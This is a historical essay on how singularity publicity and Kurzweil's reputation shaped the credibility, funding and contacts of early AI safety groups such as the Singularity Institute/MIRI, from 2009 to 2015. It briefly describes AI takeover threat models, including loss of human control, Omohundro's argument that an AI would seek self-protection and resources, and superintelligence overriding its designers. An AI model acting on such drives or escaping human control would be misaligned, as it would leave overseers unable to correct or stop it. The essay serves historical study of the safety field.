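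Markoff wrote that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. In the interim report, which came out the following month, however, Horvitz and Selman begin with the panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism" and propose no limits on research. Markoff did not invent the idea of limits, though. The panel's charge had included guidelines for research, and his story mentions the possibility of doing some work in a high-security laboratory.

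Markoff's story matches the report on superintelligence. He wrote that the researchers "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences and thought we were a long way from Hal, the computer that takes over the spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They were more concerned about robots that can kill on their own, criminals with AI tools, and lost jobs. Mitchell told Markoff that he had arrived at Asilomar thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and that the meeting made him want to speak out about the amount of data collected on people's private lives.

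Markoff also gave the history of the idea more carefully than most reporters. He started with Good, went on to Vinge, and presented Kurzweil as one enthusiast among several technologists with opposing views. In a comment on the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), he said he had learned about Good from interviewing Horvitz.

The headline's alarm spread further than the history. The news site Newser summarized the story the same day under the headline *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans* (2009), although in its text the experts conclude that runaway superintelligence "seems unlikely". Fortnow's reaction is a rare record of what a computer scientist made of such coverage at the time. He thought Markoff's article read "a bit like a bad science fiction story", but he also noted that "many reasonable AI folks" had been on the panel, and then he set out McAllester's case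 for his readers, many of them computer scientists.

The *Times* had expected the panel's report later in the year, but AAAI put the panel's charge on its home page by August 8, and the interim report appeared that month. The chairs may have hurried to publish their own account after the front-page story, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

### An agenda item or a mistake to correct?

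The panel was created at least partly because of popular attention. Horvitz, who commissioned it, told Markoff that he had expected AAAI to have to take a public position "sooner or later", because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and widespread worry about intelligent machines. His explanation is good evidence of the cause because the decision was his. Horvitz and Selman also reported that some panelists saw "a perception of urgency by non-experts", and gave as examples Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Neither is a newspaper article, so the evidence is stronger for Kurzweil's influence than for that of journalists. But Horvitz knew Good's argument well enough to teach it to a reporter, so he might have raised the subject anyway.

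According to Grosz and Stone, positive responses to the panel led Horvitz to design the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that began in 2014 and is meant to reassess the field about every five years for a century. In *Reflections and Framing*, a founding memo, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the topics to study and asked what research would help people understand and address the danger.

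Yet the same attention gave the profession a popular misconception to correct. Horvitz told Markoff that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, a comparison Rees had also made. In the 2014 memo, Horvitz wrote that anxieties about losing control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and he worried that they could slow or stop important research. The Stanford project's first report, in 2016, concentrated on the uses of AI in a typical city. Grosz and Stone explain that the panel that wrote it deliberately gave little weight to views it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic, which were common in the popular press. Grosz and Stone also wrote that AI able to do anything a person can "remains science fiction".

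Some critics thought the profession was too reassuring. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, objected to the panel's plan for outreach and saw both the panel and Kurzweil as telling the public not to be afraid. Kurzweil, whom the panel had treated as an example of radical opinion, had written that AI would reflect human values "because it will be us". Hibbard's own fears were mainly about what the owners of intelligent machines would do with them, such as supporting dictators with robot armies. The AI researcher Itamar Arel, in a reply printed with the 2012 reprint, came closer to the safety researchers' concern by asking how long people would be able to steer such machines. He warned that dismissing these scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

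Slow progress in AI explains the panel's scepticism well enough that it would be wrong to blame Kurzweil or the press. AI researchers who had never heard the word singularity would probably have doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009. Popular attention more likely affected how the panel encountered the question. The panel met it as a belief held by lay people and futurists, so the natural response was to educate those people, which it could do without asking the Singularity Institute what it thought. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides on how opinion changed, Selman recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. A calm critic with no connection to Kurzweil might still have met resistance for being an outsider.

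By 2013, AI researchers were willing to share a platform with one of those outsiders, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute. He spoke at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence on a 90-minute panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, chaired the panel, and Henry Kautz, a former AAAI president, also spoke. Bryson (2013), another speaker, recalled the discussion in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* as "intense but cordial".

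## Did the association with Kurzweil cost early safety organisations credibility?

Some people at the Singularity Institute believed that AI researchers ignored them because of Kurzweil. In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, posted *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. He wrote that a potential supporter had found the institute's website, wondered whether to take it seriously, and sent the institute's short summary of its aims to an AI researcher for an opinion. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves.

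The summary, probably the institute's 2010 statement of aims, did not mention accelerating change, so the researcher was criticising an argument the institute had not made.

### People who blamed the word

Muehlhauser's story is the most direct evidence that an AI researcher dismissed safety work because of Kurzweil, but it is weak evidence. Muehlhauser did not name the researcher or say when this happened, he seems to have heard about it from someone else, and he was telling the story to argue for a new name. He could only guess that the researcher had not read the summary. Someone who skimmed it might have mistaken the part about AI improving itself faster and faster for one of Kurzweil's exponential curves.

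He was not a machine learning researcher. He wrote about technological forecasting and the psychology of rationality, and in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* he said he had gone from intern to executive director within nine months of first contacting the institute. His job put him in a good position to see how outsiders reacted, and he suspected the researcher's mistake was common. One friend in Britain said he never used the word "singularity" when talking about the risks of AI, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version was "a bit mental".

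In the comments, one reader reported that a "prestigious academic type" had dismissed the institute "out of hand because of its name". Another asked whether a closer look would have impressed that person any more, since many of the institute's premises seemed "more far fetched than singularity". The same question should be asked about all of these stories, because a bad name damages an organisation's credibility only with people who would otherwise have thought better of it.

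Other supporters complained on LessWrong about Singularity University, the school that Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008. One anonymous commenter wrote that academics often could not tell the university and the institute apart, and that they thought the university was some kind of scam because of its fees and assumed the institute was behind it. The commenter did not say whether any of these academics worked on machine learning. Another supporter reported the same confusion in almost every conversation with outsiders, including journalists. After the university bought the Singularity Summit from the institute in 2012, one person at the institute explained the sale to a contact, who wrote back offering a product for the conference in the mistaken belief that the institute had bought it.

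Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005 and had worked for a software company, gave a similar account under his own name in *The Singularity Wars* (2013). He wrote that the two organisations had "almost nothing to do with each other" apart from the word "singularity", and that he had heard confusion from outsiders but no squabbling. He thought "artificial intelligence" was a bad label too. The software industry had avoided the term since the AI winter of the early 1990s, and his own company did not use it even internally, although one of its founders had a doctorate in computer science. Both phrases in the institute's full name could therefore put off technical people, and Kurzweil was responsible for the reputation of only one.

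The science journalist John Horgan admitted to making the mistake himself. He interviewed Yudkowsky for a video site in 2008, and years later wrote that it went badly because he took Yudkowsky for "a disciple of Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil" (Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*). Horgan was not a machine learning researcher either, but he is the best of these witnesses because he was describing his own error and had no reason to invent it. He was also much better informed than most reporters, and debated Kurzweil the same year as the interview. If he confused Yudkowsky's views with Kurzweil's, a machine learning researcher who had only seen a magazine cover had little chance of telling them apart.

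By his later article, Horgan understood the difference. He now called Yudkowsky "a stubbornly original theorist of intelligence" and nobody's follower, but still introduced him as an example of a smart person who believes preposterous things. Horgan also still asked why he himself was wrong to call the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody can settle a question about computers by psychoanalysing the people who ask it. Suppose an AI improves itself, and each improvement lets it find another *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements grow and the result is Good's intelligence explosion. If *k* is below 1, they shrink towards zero. With *k* at one half, all the later improvements together only equal the first. Horgan and Yudkowsky were now disagreeing about the institute's own claim, but Horgan was no closer to accepting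 it.

### AI researchers who were not put off

Several well-known AI researchers were willing to appear at a conference with "singularity" in its name. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists Sebastian Thrun, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig as speakers, alongside Kurzweil. Norvig had written the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell, and the edition in use by 2012 had several pages on the risks of AI and discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's work. This coverage is better evidence of credibility than a conference talk, because Russell and Norvig were choosing what AI students should read.

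Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute, gave another example in a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). He said that Moshe Looks, who worked on general AI at Google, had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". Tallinn was trying to make the institute look good, so he had reason to pick the most flattering remark he knew.

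In December 2012 four members of the institute visited IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory known for its research on neural networks. Steunebrink (2012), a researcher there, emailed colleagues an invitation to a half-hour talk and to discussions afterwards about the impacts and safety of future AI. His email included a description of the institute that cited coverage of the Summit in *Time*, the *New York Times* and four other outlets as a recommendation. One of the laboratory's directors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had spoken at the Summit in 2009. The institute's name and publicity did not stop the visitors from getting a hearing, though the invitation does not show that anyone at IDSIA agreed with them.

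These examples are also a selected sample, because researchers who wanted nothing to do with the Summit would have declined quietly, and the institute had no reason to publish their names.

### Karnofsky's explanation

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran GiveWell, thought the institute's main problem was the quality of its work. He had been sympathetic to the subject from the start, writing in June 2010 that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion" (GiveWell, 2010). He did not say why they did. He already doubted that the institute was a good use of donors' money, but he planned to attend the Summit to learn more.

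Karnofsky (2011) published notes from an interview with the institute's staff the following February. He told them that he accepted many of their most controversial views, including that a badly designed AI could wipe out humanity. He admitted that he knew little about AI research, so he had looked at how people with more knowledge reacted. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed, for much the same reasons as he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Summit, but few endorsed the institute's mission.

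The staff answered that their most impressive supporters were probably the investor Peter Thiel and Tallinn, who had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal without finding one. Neither man was an AI researcher. Karnofsky wanted achievements that an outsider could judge, and suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to build better speech recognition or translation software. The staff said they were working on academic papers, but worried that publishing useful techniques could help someone else build a dangerous AI first. This caution ruled out the kind of result that machine learning researchers were most likely to respect.

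Karnofsky published a full review in 2012. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, made three objections to its argument.

He began by imagining that the institute had finished its theory of Friendly AI and that a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof. He still thought the chance of disaster was over 90%. The designers might have defined safety wrongly, chosen values with unforeseen consequences, or given the AI a flawed model of the world. They would be "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without having tested it.

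Karnofsky then argued that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A navigation program is a tool because it finds the route that best meets the user's requirements and displays it, whereas an agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky expected that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, even in a very intelligent system, and have the program show people its conclusions. Programmers could then use the tool to study how to build a safe agent. He found almost nothing in the institute's writing that explained why advanced AI had to be an agent.

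Finally, he thought the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. Before general AI arrived, narrower AI programs might change the world so much that any theory from 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, or nearly so.

None of these objections is about Kurzweil's forecasts. Karnofsky did mention that advanced AI might be too far off to matter, but he listed this among several lesser doubts and wrote that he would find the institute's case strong if those were his only ones. An AI researcher who read the summary as carefully might have raised the same three objections, whatever name was on the first page.

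Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, the institute's leaders, argued in reply that a very powerful tool could also go wrong in hidden ways, so its designers would need the same expertise as the designers of a safe agent. They added that agents would be more useful than tools, so even if the first six teams to build advanced AI were careful, the seventh might not be. Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI might fail, but thought it more dangerous not to try to build one. He denied that the institute was betting on one scenario, because it wanted to train experts who could respond to whatever kind of AI arrived. The point about the seventh team is a good one, but people outside the institute's circle could not easily weigh such replies before 2012, because the institute had not set them out clearly. Muehlhauser conceded this after reading a draft of the review, when he told Karnofsky that the complaints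 were either correct or ones the institute had not answered "in clear argumentative writing".

The rest of the review was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought it published little for its size and put too much effort into popular books and rationality training. He saw no evidence for its apparent belief that its staff and supporters were unusually rational. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

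Karnofsky mentioned Kurzweil only in his remarks about endorsements. Supporters had cited Kurzweil and Thiel to him as impressive backers of the institute, but Karnofsky had watched both men speak at Summits and thought they disagreed with it. Kurzweil seemed to regard safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions, with no need for a special theory of Friendly AI, and Karnofsky found that view sensible. He wrote that a clear public statement from the two men supporting the institute's arguments would improve his opinion of it somewhat, so Kurzweil's reputation did not count against the institute with him.

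Muehlhauser accepted much of this criticism too. He said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements and pointed to the pages in the AI textbook as a better sign of recognition. It had done little research because it first needed enough money and supporters to hire a research team. It had won court judgments against two former employees over the theft but had recovered only a few thousand dollars so far. It had also tightened its controls. He acknowledged that the institute had a bad reputation among some people, which a new organisation would not have.

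Karnofsky was no closer to machine learning than Muehlhauser was, and a charity evaluator may care more about management than a scientist would. But he had read most of what the institute published, whereas the researcher in Muehlhauser's story apparently had not finished a short summary. Both accounts can be true, because they describe different readers. The name may have reduced the number of AI researchers who looked at the institute's work, and many of those who did look may have lost interest because of its quality. How much damage the name did would then depend on how many of the researchers it put off would have stayed interested if they had read further. Karnofsky's and Horgan's reactions suggest that many would not have.

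The Future of Humanity Institute provides a rough comparison. It worked on many of the same questions without "singularity" in its name, belonged to Oxford, and published far more in academic journals. Yet AAAI's 2009 panel included nobody from either organisation, so a neutral name and a famous university were not enough at that point. By 2013 Sandberg was speaking at a major AI conference, which suggests that the Oxford group had some advantage, but its university and publications could explain that as well as its name could. The neutral name also did not fully prevent the association, since *IEEE Spectrum* had called Bostrom a "true believer" in the singularity.

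### The sale and the new name

On December 6, 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and was acquiring the Singularity Institute's brand and web address, singularity.org. Muehlhauser said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gave the same reason and told supporters that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a team working on Friendly AI. The institute became MIRI the next month, and again said the change was meant to avoid confusion with Singularity University.

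None of these statements mentions AI researchers who thought the institute was promoting Kurzweil's curves. In June, however, Muehlhauser had worried that the word was keeping the institute away from "many of the people we care most about reaching". He had also written that the institute would almost certainly not change its name within a year, but it did so seven months later. The sale therefore explains the timing but does not rule out the earlier motive, because Muehlhauser could hardly have said in the buyer's press release that scientists associated its newly bought brand with cranks.

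The institute considered researchers' views when it chose the new name. MIRI reported that researchers in its market research had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They recommended a general name, and MIRI pointed to university laboratories that had chosen names this way. Researchers' views mattered because MIRI hoped to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. But MIRI did not say how many researchers it had asked, what they worked on, or what they thought of the old name. One LessWrong user had objected in June that the institute was considering an expensive and risky step on the basis of anecdotes, and the institute never published stronger evidence.

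The sale of the brand shows that "singularity" was still worth something to a school that taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technology. The word could have appealed to that audience even if it put scientists off.

Events after January 2013 cannot show how much the association with Kurzweil had hurt the Singularity Institute's credibility. Around the time it changed its name to MIRI, the institute also gave up the Singularity Summit, handed its rationality training to a separate organisation, and began to spend more of its money on technical research. If AI researchers took MIRI more seriously than they had taken the Singularity Institute, any of these changes could be the reason.

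### The press or the institute?

Muehlhauser blamed the success of Kurzweil's book, not journalists, for leading most people to take "the singularity" to mean accelerating change. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, wrote *The Singularity Is Far* a week after reading the book. He treated superintelligent AI, molecular robots, uploaded minds and eternal life as parts of one package that he thought less likely than many enthusiasts did. Scientists like Aaronson could connect AI with Kurzweil's other predictions without reading any press coverage.

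The institute can't fairly be blamed for its original name. It chose the name in 2000, five years before Kurzweil's book and eight years before the founding of Singularity University, whose co-founder Peter Diamandis got the idea while reading Kurzweil (Scientific American's *Singularity University*). But from 2006 the institute ran the Summit with Kurzweil's help, and its own publicity often put him first.

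In July 2009 the Singularity Institute (2009) issued a press release describing that year's Summit as devoted to understanding "increasing intelligence and accelerating change". Yudkowsky had distanced himself from accelerating change less than two years earlier. The release quotes only Kurzweil and lists him first among the selected speakers. The list includes people who would talk about uploading minds and extending human life, but it leaves out Yudkowsky, who was also due to speak. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears once, in the name of the laboratory where Schmidhuber worked. A reporter who relied on this release would have described the event as the institute had advertised it, with a focus on Kurzweil and immortality.

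The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky at length and was to speak at the same Summit, criticised the programme on his blog in *Singularity PR Dupes?* (2009). He noted that most of the distinguished speakers would stick to their usual subjects, and that only Kurzweil and two people from the institute would directly defend the controversial claims. He suspected that the organisers hoped to gain credibility from respectable guests who had not endorsed those claims. Hanson thought that many people, perhaps most, considered ideas about the singularity silly or crazy. If he was right about the plan, it also carried a risk, because an AI researcher who looked at the programme would see Kurzweil, not the distinguished guests, making the case for the singularity. One of Hanson's readers urged everyone involved to drop the "dopey" terminology, more than three years before the institute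 did.

Even the AP's description of Kurzweil as the institute's director had some basis in what the institute had told people. Fox recalled seeing him on its list of board members as far back as 2007. Muehlhauser, who joined later, checked the minutes and told Fox there had been a miscommunication. Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting, and for most of his time on the board he did not know he was on it.

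Journalists made other mistakes, such as the AP's wrong date for the singularity, and Bailey's article in *Reason* shows that they could have distinguished Kurzweil's ideas from the institute's. They spread the association to far more people than would read a small charity's press release. But the institute had helped to create that association, and it kept featuring Kurzweil at its Summit for years after Yudkowsky had explained why their ideas were different. In a comment on Fox's essay, one supporter was delighted that the Summit had ended and called it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it.

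The confusion lasted into the sale. In its announcement, Singularity University first said that the Singularity Institute founded the Summit in 2006, but a few paragraphs later named Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as the founders.

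## What money, people and contacts did the publicity bring?

The best case that the singularity helped AI safety research starts with Thiel's support. A news report reposted by Chess Daily News called him a principal backer of the 2007 Summit and predicted that more than 700 scientists and technology executives would attend. At the 2009 Summit, he called the singularity the single most important economic, political and technological question, according to Forbes. Two hedge fund managers said they had flown in from London just for the weekend. AAAI's panel had published its sceptical report only two months before the Summit.

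In the cases with good records, private contacts usually contributed the most, the Summit some, and press articles very little. It is easy to give publicity too much credit, because a friend might interest an investor in the subject just as a magazine article might, and people who met at the Summit might have met anyway.

### DeepMind's first investor

The clearest case is DeepMind, the London company whose program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. In August 2010 one of its founders, Demis Hassabis, spoke at the Summit in San Francisco about using neuroscience to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task a person can. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get the invitation and that the lecture was "an alibi" for getting the one minute he needed with Thiel.

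Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis over several years for his biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky and Thiel had sat on a panel together at the previous Summit. The New Atlantis reported that Thiel said there that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction and with influencing Thiel's early investments in AI.

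Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. In Ferriss's interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby says that Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested $2 million at a valuation of $4 million and got half the company. At 2010 exchange rates £1.4 million was about $2.2 million, so they are probably describing the same investment. Jaan Tallinn's fund joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, though he is sometimes listed among DeepMind's original backers. By the third round, the partners at Founders Fund were asking what DeepMind's product would be. The firm put in some money but withdrew at the last minute from leading the round.

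Press coverage played almost no part in this investment. Thiel had backed the Summit for at least three years, and Hassabis went there to find him. The Summit mattered more, though Legg already knew Yudkowsky's circle and might have arranged an introduction without it. Hassabis evidently thought the invitation was worth a year's effort, and he had few alternatives. The closest he had come to a serious investor was an eccentric financier who thought of AGI as "finding God's algorithm". Even after Thiel was interested, another Founders Fund partner, Luke Nosek, had to persuade colleagues who disliked the idea of backing a company in London.

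The singularity's poor reputation put AI researchers off, but it may have helped attract investors who look for ideas that respectable people dismiss. According to LessWrong's *Book review* of the biography, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream.

But Thiel had told the 2009 Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He was not paying for safety, and DeepMind aimed to build AGI, so Yudkowsky's introduction helped start a company doing what his institute worried about.

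Safety researchers did gain some allies inside DeepMind. In a 2009 lecture, which Mallaby credits with leading to the company's foundation, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 and warned that people might be unable to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he had no answer. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders negotiated an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI they built. Millicosm's review calls that plan a complete failure because the board no longer exists. Still, by 2015 the founders of a leading machine learning laboratory, which the Summit had helped to fund, were willing to sign a public letter about AI safety.

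### Two visitors to the Summit

Holden Karnofsky also attended the 2010 Summit, but not because of press coverage. In the June post on GiveWell's blog announcing that he would attend, he wrote that he knew the subject only from two other blogs, LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, and from talking to Michael Vassar, the institute's president. Several of his readers had asked him whether to donate.

In the comments that August he explained why he was unwilling to recommend the institute. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, or one death on average, if he trusted the numbers. But he had no idea how likely the institute was to succeed, and he thought it would be foolish to give money just because the possible benefit was so large. He compared this to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical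 reward. A big enough promise seems to make handing over the wallet a good bet, however little you believe the stranger.

The Summit did not persuade him. In January 2012 he wrote that he still stood by everything in the 2010 post, and he published his long critical review of the institute that year. Yet he stayed interested, and Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, made AI risk one of its priorities in March 2015. Nick Beckstead, the first reader to comment on the 2010 post, later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then at GiveWell, where he took part in decisions about its first large AI safety grant. Blogs and personal contacts explain these developments better than the Summit does.

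The Summit had a more direct effect on David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. The institute invited him to speak at the 2009 meeting. He had followed such ideas since he was a student, but he credited the invitation with making him think harder about them. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the result, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, in 2010. Chalmers set out Good's argument in numbered steps, so a critic could now say which one failed. The steps go from AI at human level, to AI smarter than any person, to AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

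The journal later printed more than twenty replies, including some from AI researchers such as Drew McDermott, who had worried about crackpottery in 1976. Replying did not imply agreement, and machine learning researchers do not usually read journals about consciousness. But established scholars were answering the argument in print under their own names, and Muehlhauser was right to count the exchange among the Summit's successes. The word "singularity" in the paper's title did not prevent the exchange, although Chalmers himself suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had caused some of the academic resistance to it.

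### Students who heard of Kurzweil first

Kurzweil also drew young people towards AI, although nobody knows how many. David Krueger thought AI was science fiction when he arrived at Reed College in Oregon in 2007. A student who admired Kurzweil persuaded him that it was a real field of research and that its success would be the most important event in human history. Krueger then took every course he could find related to AI.

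Kurzweil's dates did not persuade him. He still thought human-level AI was probably a century away until late 2012, when he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had just won a major image recognition competition. In an afternoon he cut his estimate to a couple of decades. The next year he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of the best places in the world for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He was already worried about human extinction, partly because he was pessimistic about society and partly because of arguments he had come across in what he called obscure corners of the internet.

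Kurzweil's admirer interested Krueger in AI, other people's writing helped to make him worry about it, and Hinton's results gave him a reason to make it his career. Without the admirer, he might not have been looking out for results like Hinton's. The combination was valuable to safety research because Krueger became a machine learning researcher and could argue with his colleagues as one of them. But stories like his come from people who stayed. A student who read about uploaded minds, found the idea ridiculous and chose another subject would have no reason to tell anyone. Kurzweil's optimism could also lead an enthusiast to try to build AI faster and never think about safety.

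### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, about ten times what MIRI had spent on technical work the year before. He gave the money to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation that Tallinn had helped to found, after attending its conference in Puerto Rico. Tallinn had also paid for the conference. CSER, a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had co-founded and that Musk already advised, helped to organise it. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) credits the conference with launching all of FLI's work that year.

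Musk gave a different kind of reason for his donation, which was that AI researchers already supported AI safety research. After the conference, they had signed an open letter calling for it. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and reports that he agreed with them.

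Musk may have heard about the risks of AI from people who met through the 2010 Summit, since he was a friend of Thiel's and had owned a small stake in DeepMind before Google bought it. But this is a guess about private conversations, and he could have learned about the subject in other ways.

FLI set aside about $6 million for a first round of grants, and nearly 300 teams applied. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy saw good proposals that FLI could not afford and added $1,186,000. A panel then chose 37 projects. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a new centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the award as a joint grant to the Oxford and Cambridge institutes. In 2018, after a second call for proposals, FLI awarded another $2 million of Musk's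 money to ten projects, according to Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018).

Private networks still existed. GiveWell disclosed that it now employed Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, and that his successor at MIRI shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. MIRI received one of the 37 grants, and Grace (2015) reported another, of $49,310, in *New funding for AI Impacts*. However, a panel of AI experts had reviewed the proposals, and GiveWell thought the panel favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety groups.

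The number of grants that went to academic machine learning groups depends on how broadly that category is defined. In a review 18 months later, Open Philanthropy counted six grants for policy and strategy, two for rationality training, and eight to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps with the early safety groups. If those categories do not overlap, the other 21 of the 37 grants went mostly to university computer scientists. Judging by their titles, eight to ten of the 37 projects were mainly about machine learning. The others dealt with subjects such as proving that software is correct or reasoning about ethics.

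Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley received $342,727 to build systems that infer what people want by watching what they do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, studied how a system can recognise a situation its designers did not foresee, so that it can act cautiously and ask for help. IDSIA, the Swiss laboratory that four members of the Singularity Institute had visited in 2012, proposed to test self-improving systems under pressure as they learned from experience. In its summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, IDSIA criticised the usual method of proving mathematically that such systems are safe, which MIRI was using its own grant to develop.

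The programme was weakest in deep learning, which by then was the most important part of machine learning. GiveWell found deep learning "somewhat under-represented" and suspected that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork. The average grant was around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student.

Grant-holders had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, according to FLI figures cited in Open Philanthropy's review. The papers amount to little more than one per project, though many projects had another 18 months to run. One workshop was at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, a major meeting in the field. The open letter was also part of the reason an official at the National Science Foundation, a large US government funder of research, contacted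 Russell. He pressed the foundation to include similar language in a call for proposals.

### Money and standing

Before 2015, singularity publicity brought money and enthusiasts but little standing among AI researchers. Thiel could invest without any scientist's approval, Chalmers is a philosopher, and Krueger was a student.

Money can pay for work that earns credibility later, and Musk's grants are good evidence of this. Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, the presidents of the field's two main associations, accepted grants and publicly praised the programme. Open Philanthropy thought Musk's grants had made safety research seem more legitimate, though it was unsure by how much. A later grant from Open Philanthropy helped Russell found the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The academics who joined him included Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009.

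But Kurzweil had little to do with those grants. FLI announced the winners without mentioning the singularity, and its president, Max Tegmark, complained that the *Terminator* story "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". The Summit did help the Singularity Institute meet donors while AI researchers ignored it, which is the best remaining argument for the publicity. Tallinn, one of those donors, later paid for the conference that led to Musk's gift. If the Summit kept the institute going long enough to interest Tallinn, it deserves some credit, but only a small share, because he and the other organisers still had to win over the researchers in other ways.

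Accepting a grant is also weaker evidence of a researcher's views than it looks, because researchers need money. After 18 months, Open Philanthropy was more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the applicants would have done anyway. Scientists can also do useful safety work without believing in superintelligence. Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas, received $200,000 in the 2018 round for research on safe robot behaviour, although he and Grosz still called human-level AI science fiction that year.

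## What changed when Hawking, Musk and Bostrom led the coverage in 2014 and 2015?

In 2014 journalists who wanted a warning about AI could quote people far more famous than Yudkowsky. Stephen Hawking was perhaps the best-known scientist alive, and Elon Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. Neither did AI research, but both warned about people losing control of intelligent machines, while Kurzweil had mostly talked about people merging with them. Bostrom published the full argument that year in *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Bill Gates recommended.

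### Bostrom's argument

In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage noted that earlier writing on the subject had mostly consisted of conference papers, edited collections and books by journalists. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In Brundage's example, a mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom added a version of Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources, and concluded that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic unless its designers took great care.

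He then asked how fast such a system might improve. He treated its rate of improvement as optimization power (the effort going into the work) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further progress). Suppose the AI does most of the design work itself, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If the difficulty stays the same, each doubling takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential. If the difficulty doubles too, the system improves by the same amount each year.

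Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher in Montreal, thought the difficulty might rise faster than that. In a passage that Brundage quotes, Bengio suggested that AI research could one day hit "a kind of wall" because problems become exponentially more complex. He thought the same wall might explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours, but added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. Robin Hanson was doubtful for a different reason. He thought of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills, with no single improvement that would let one project advance them all and overtake the rest of the world.

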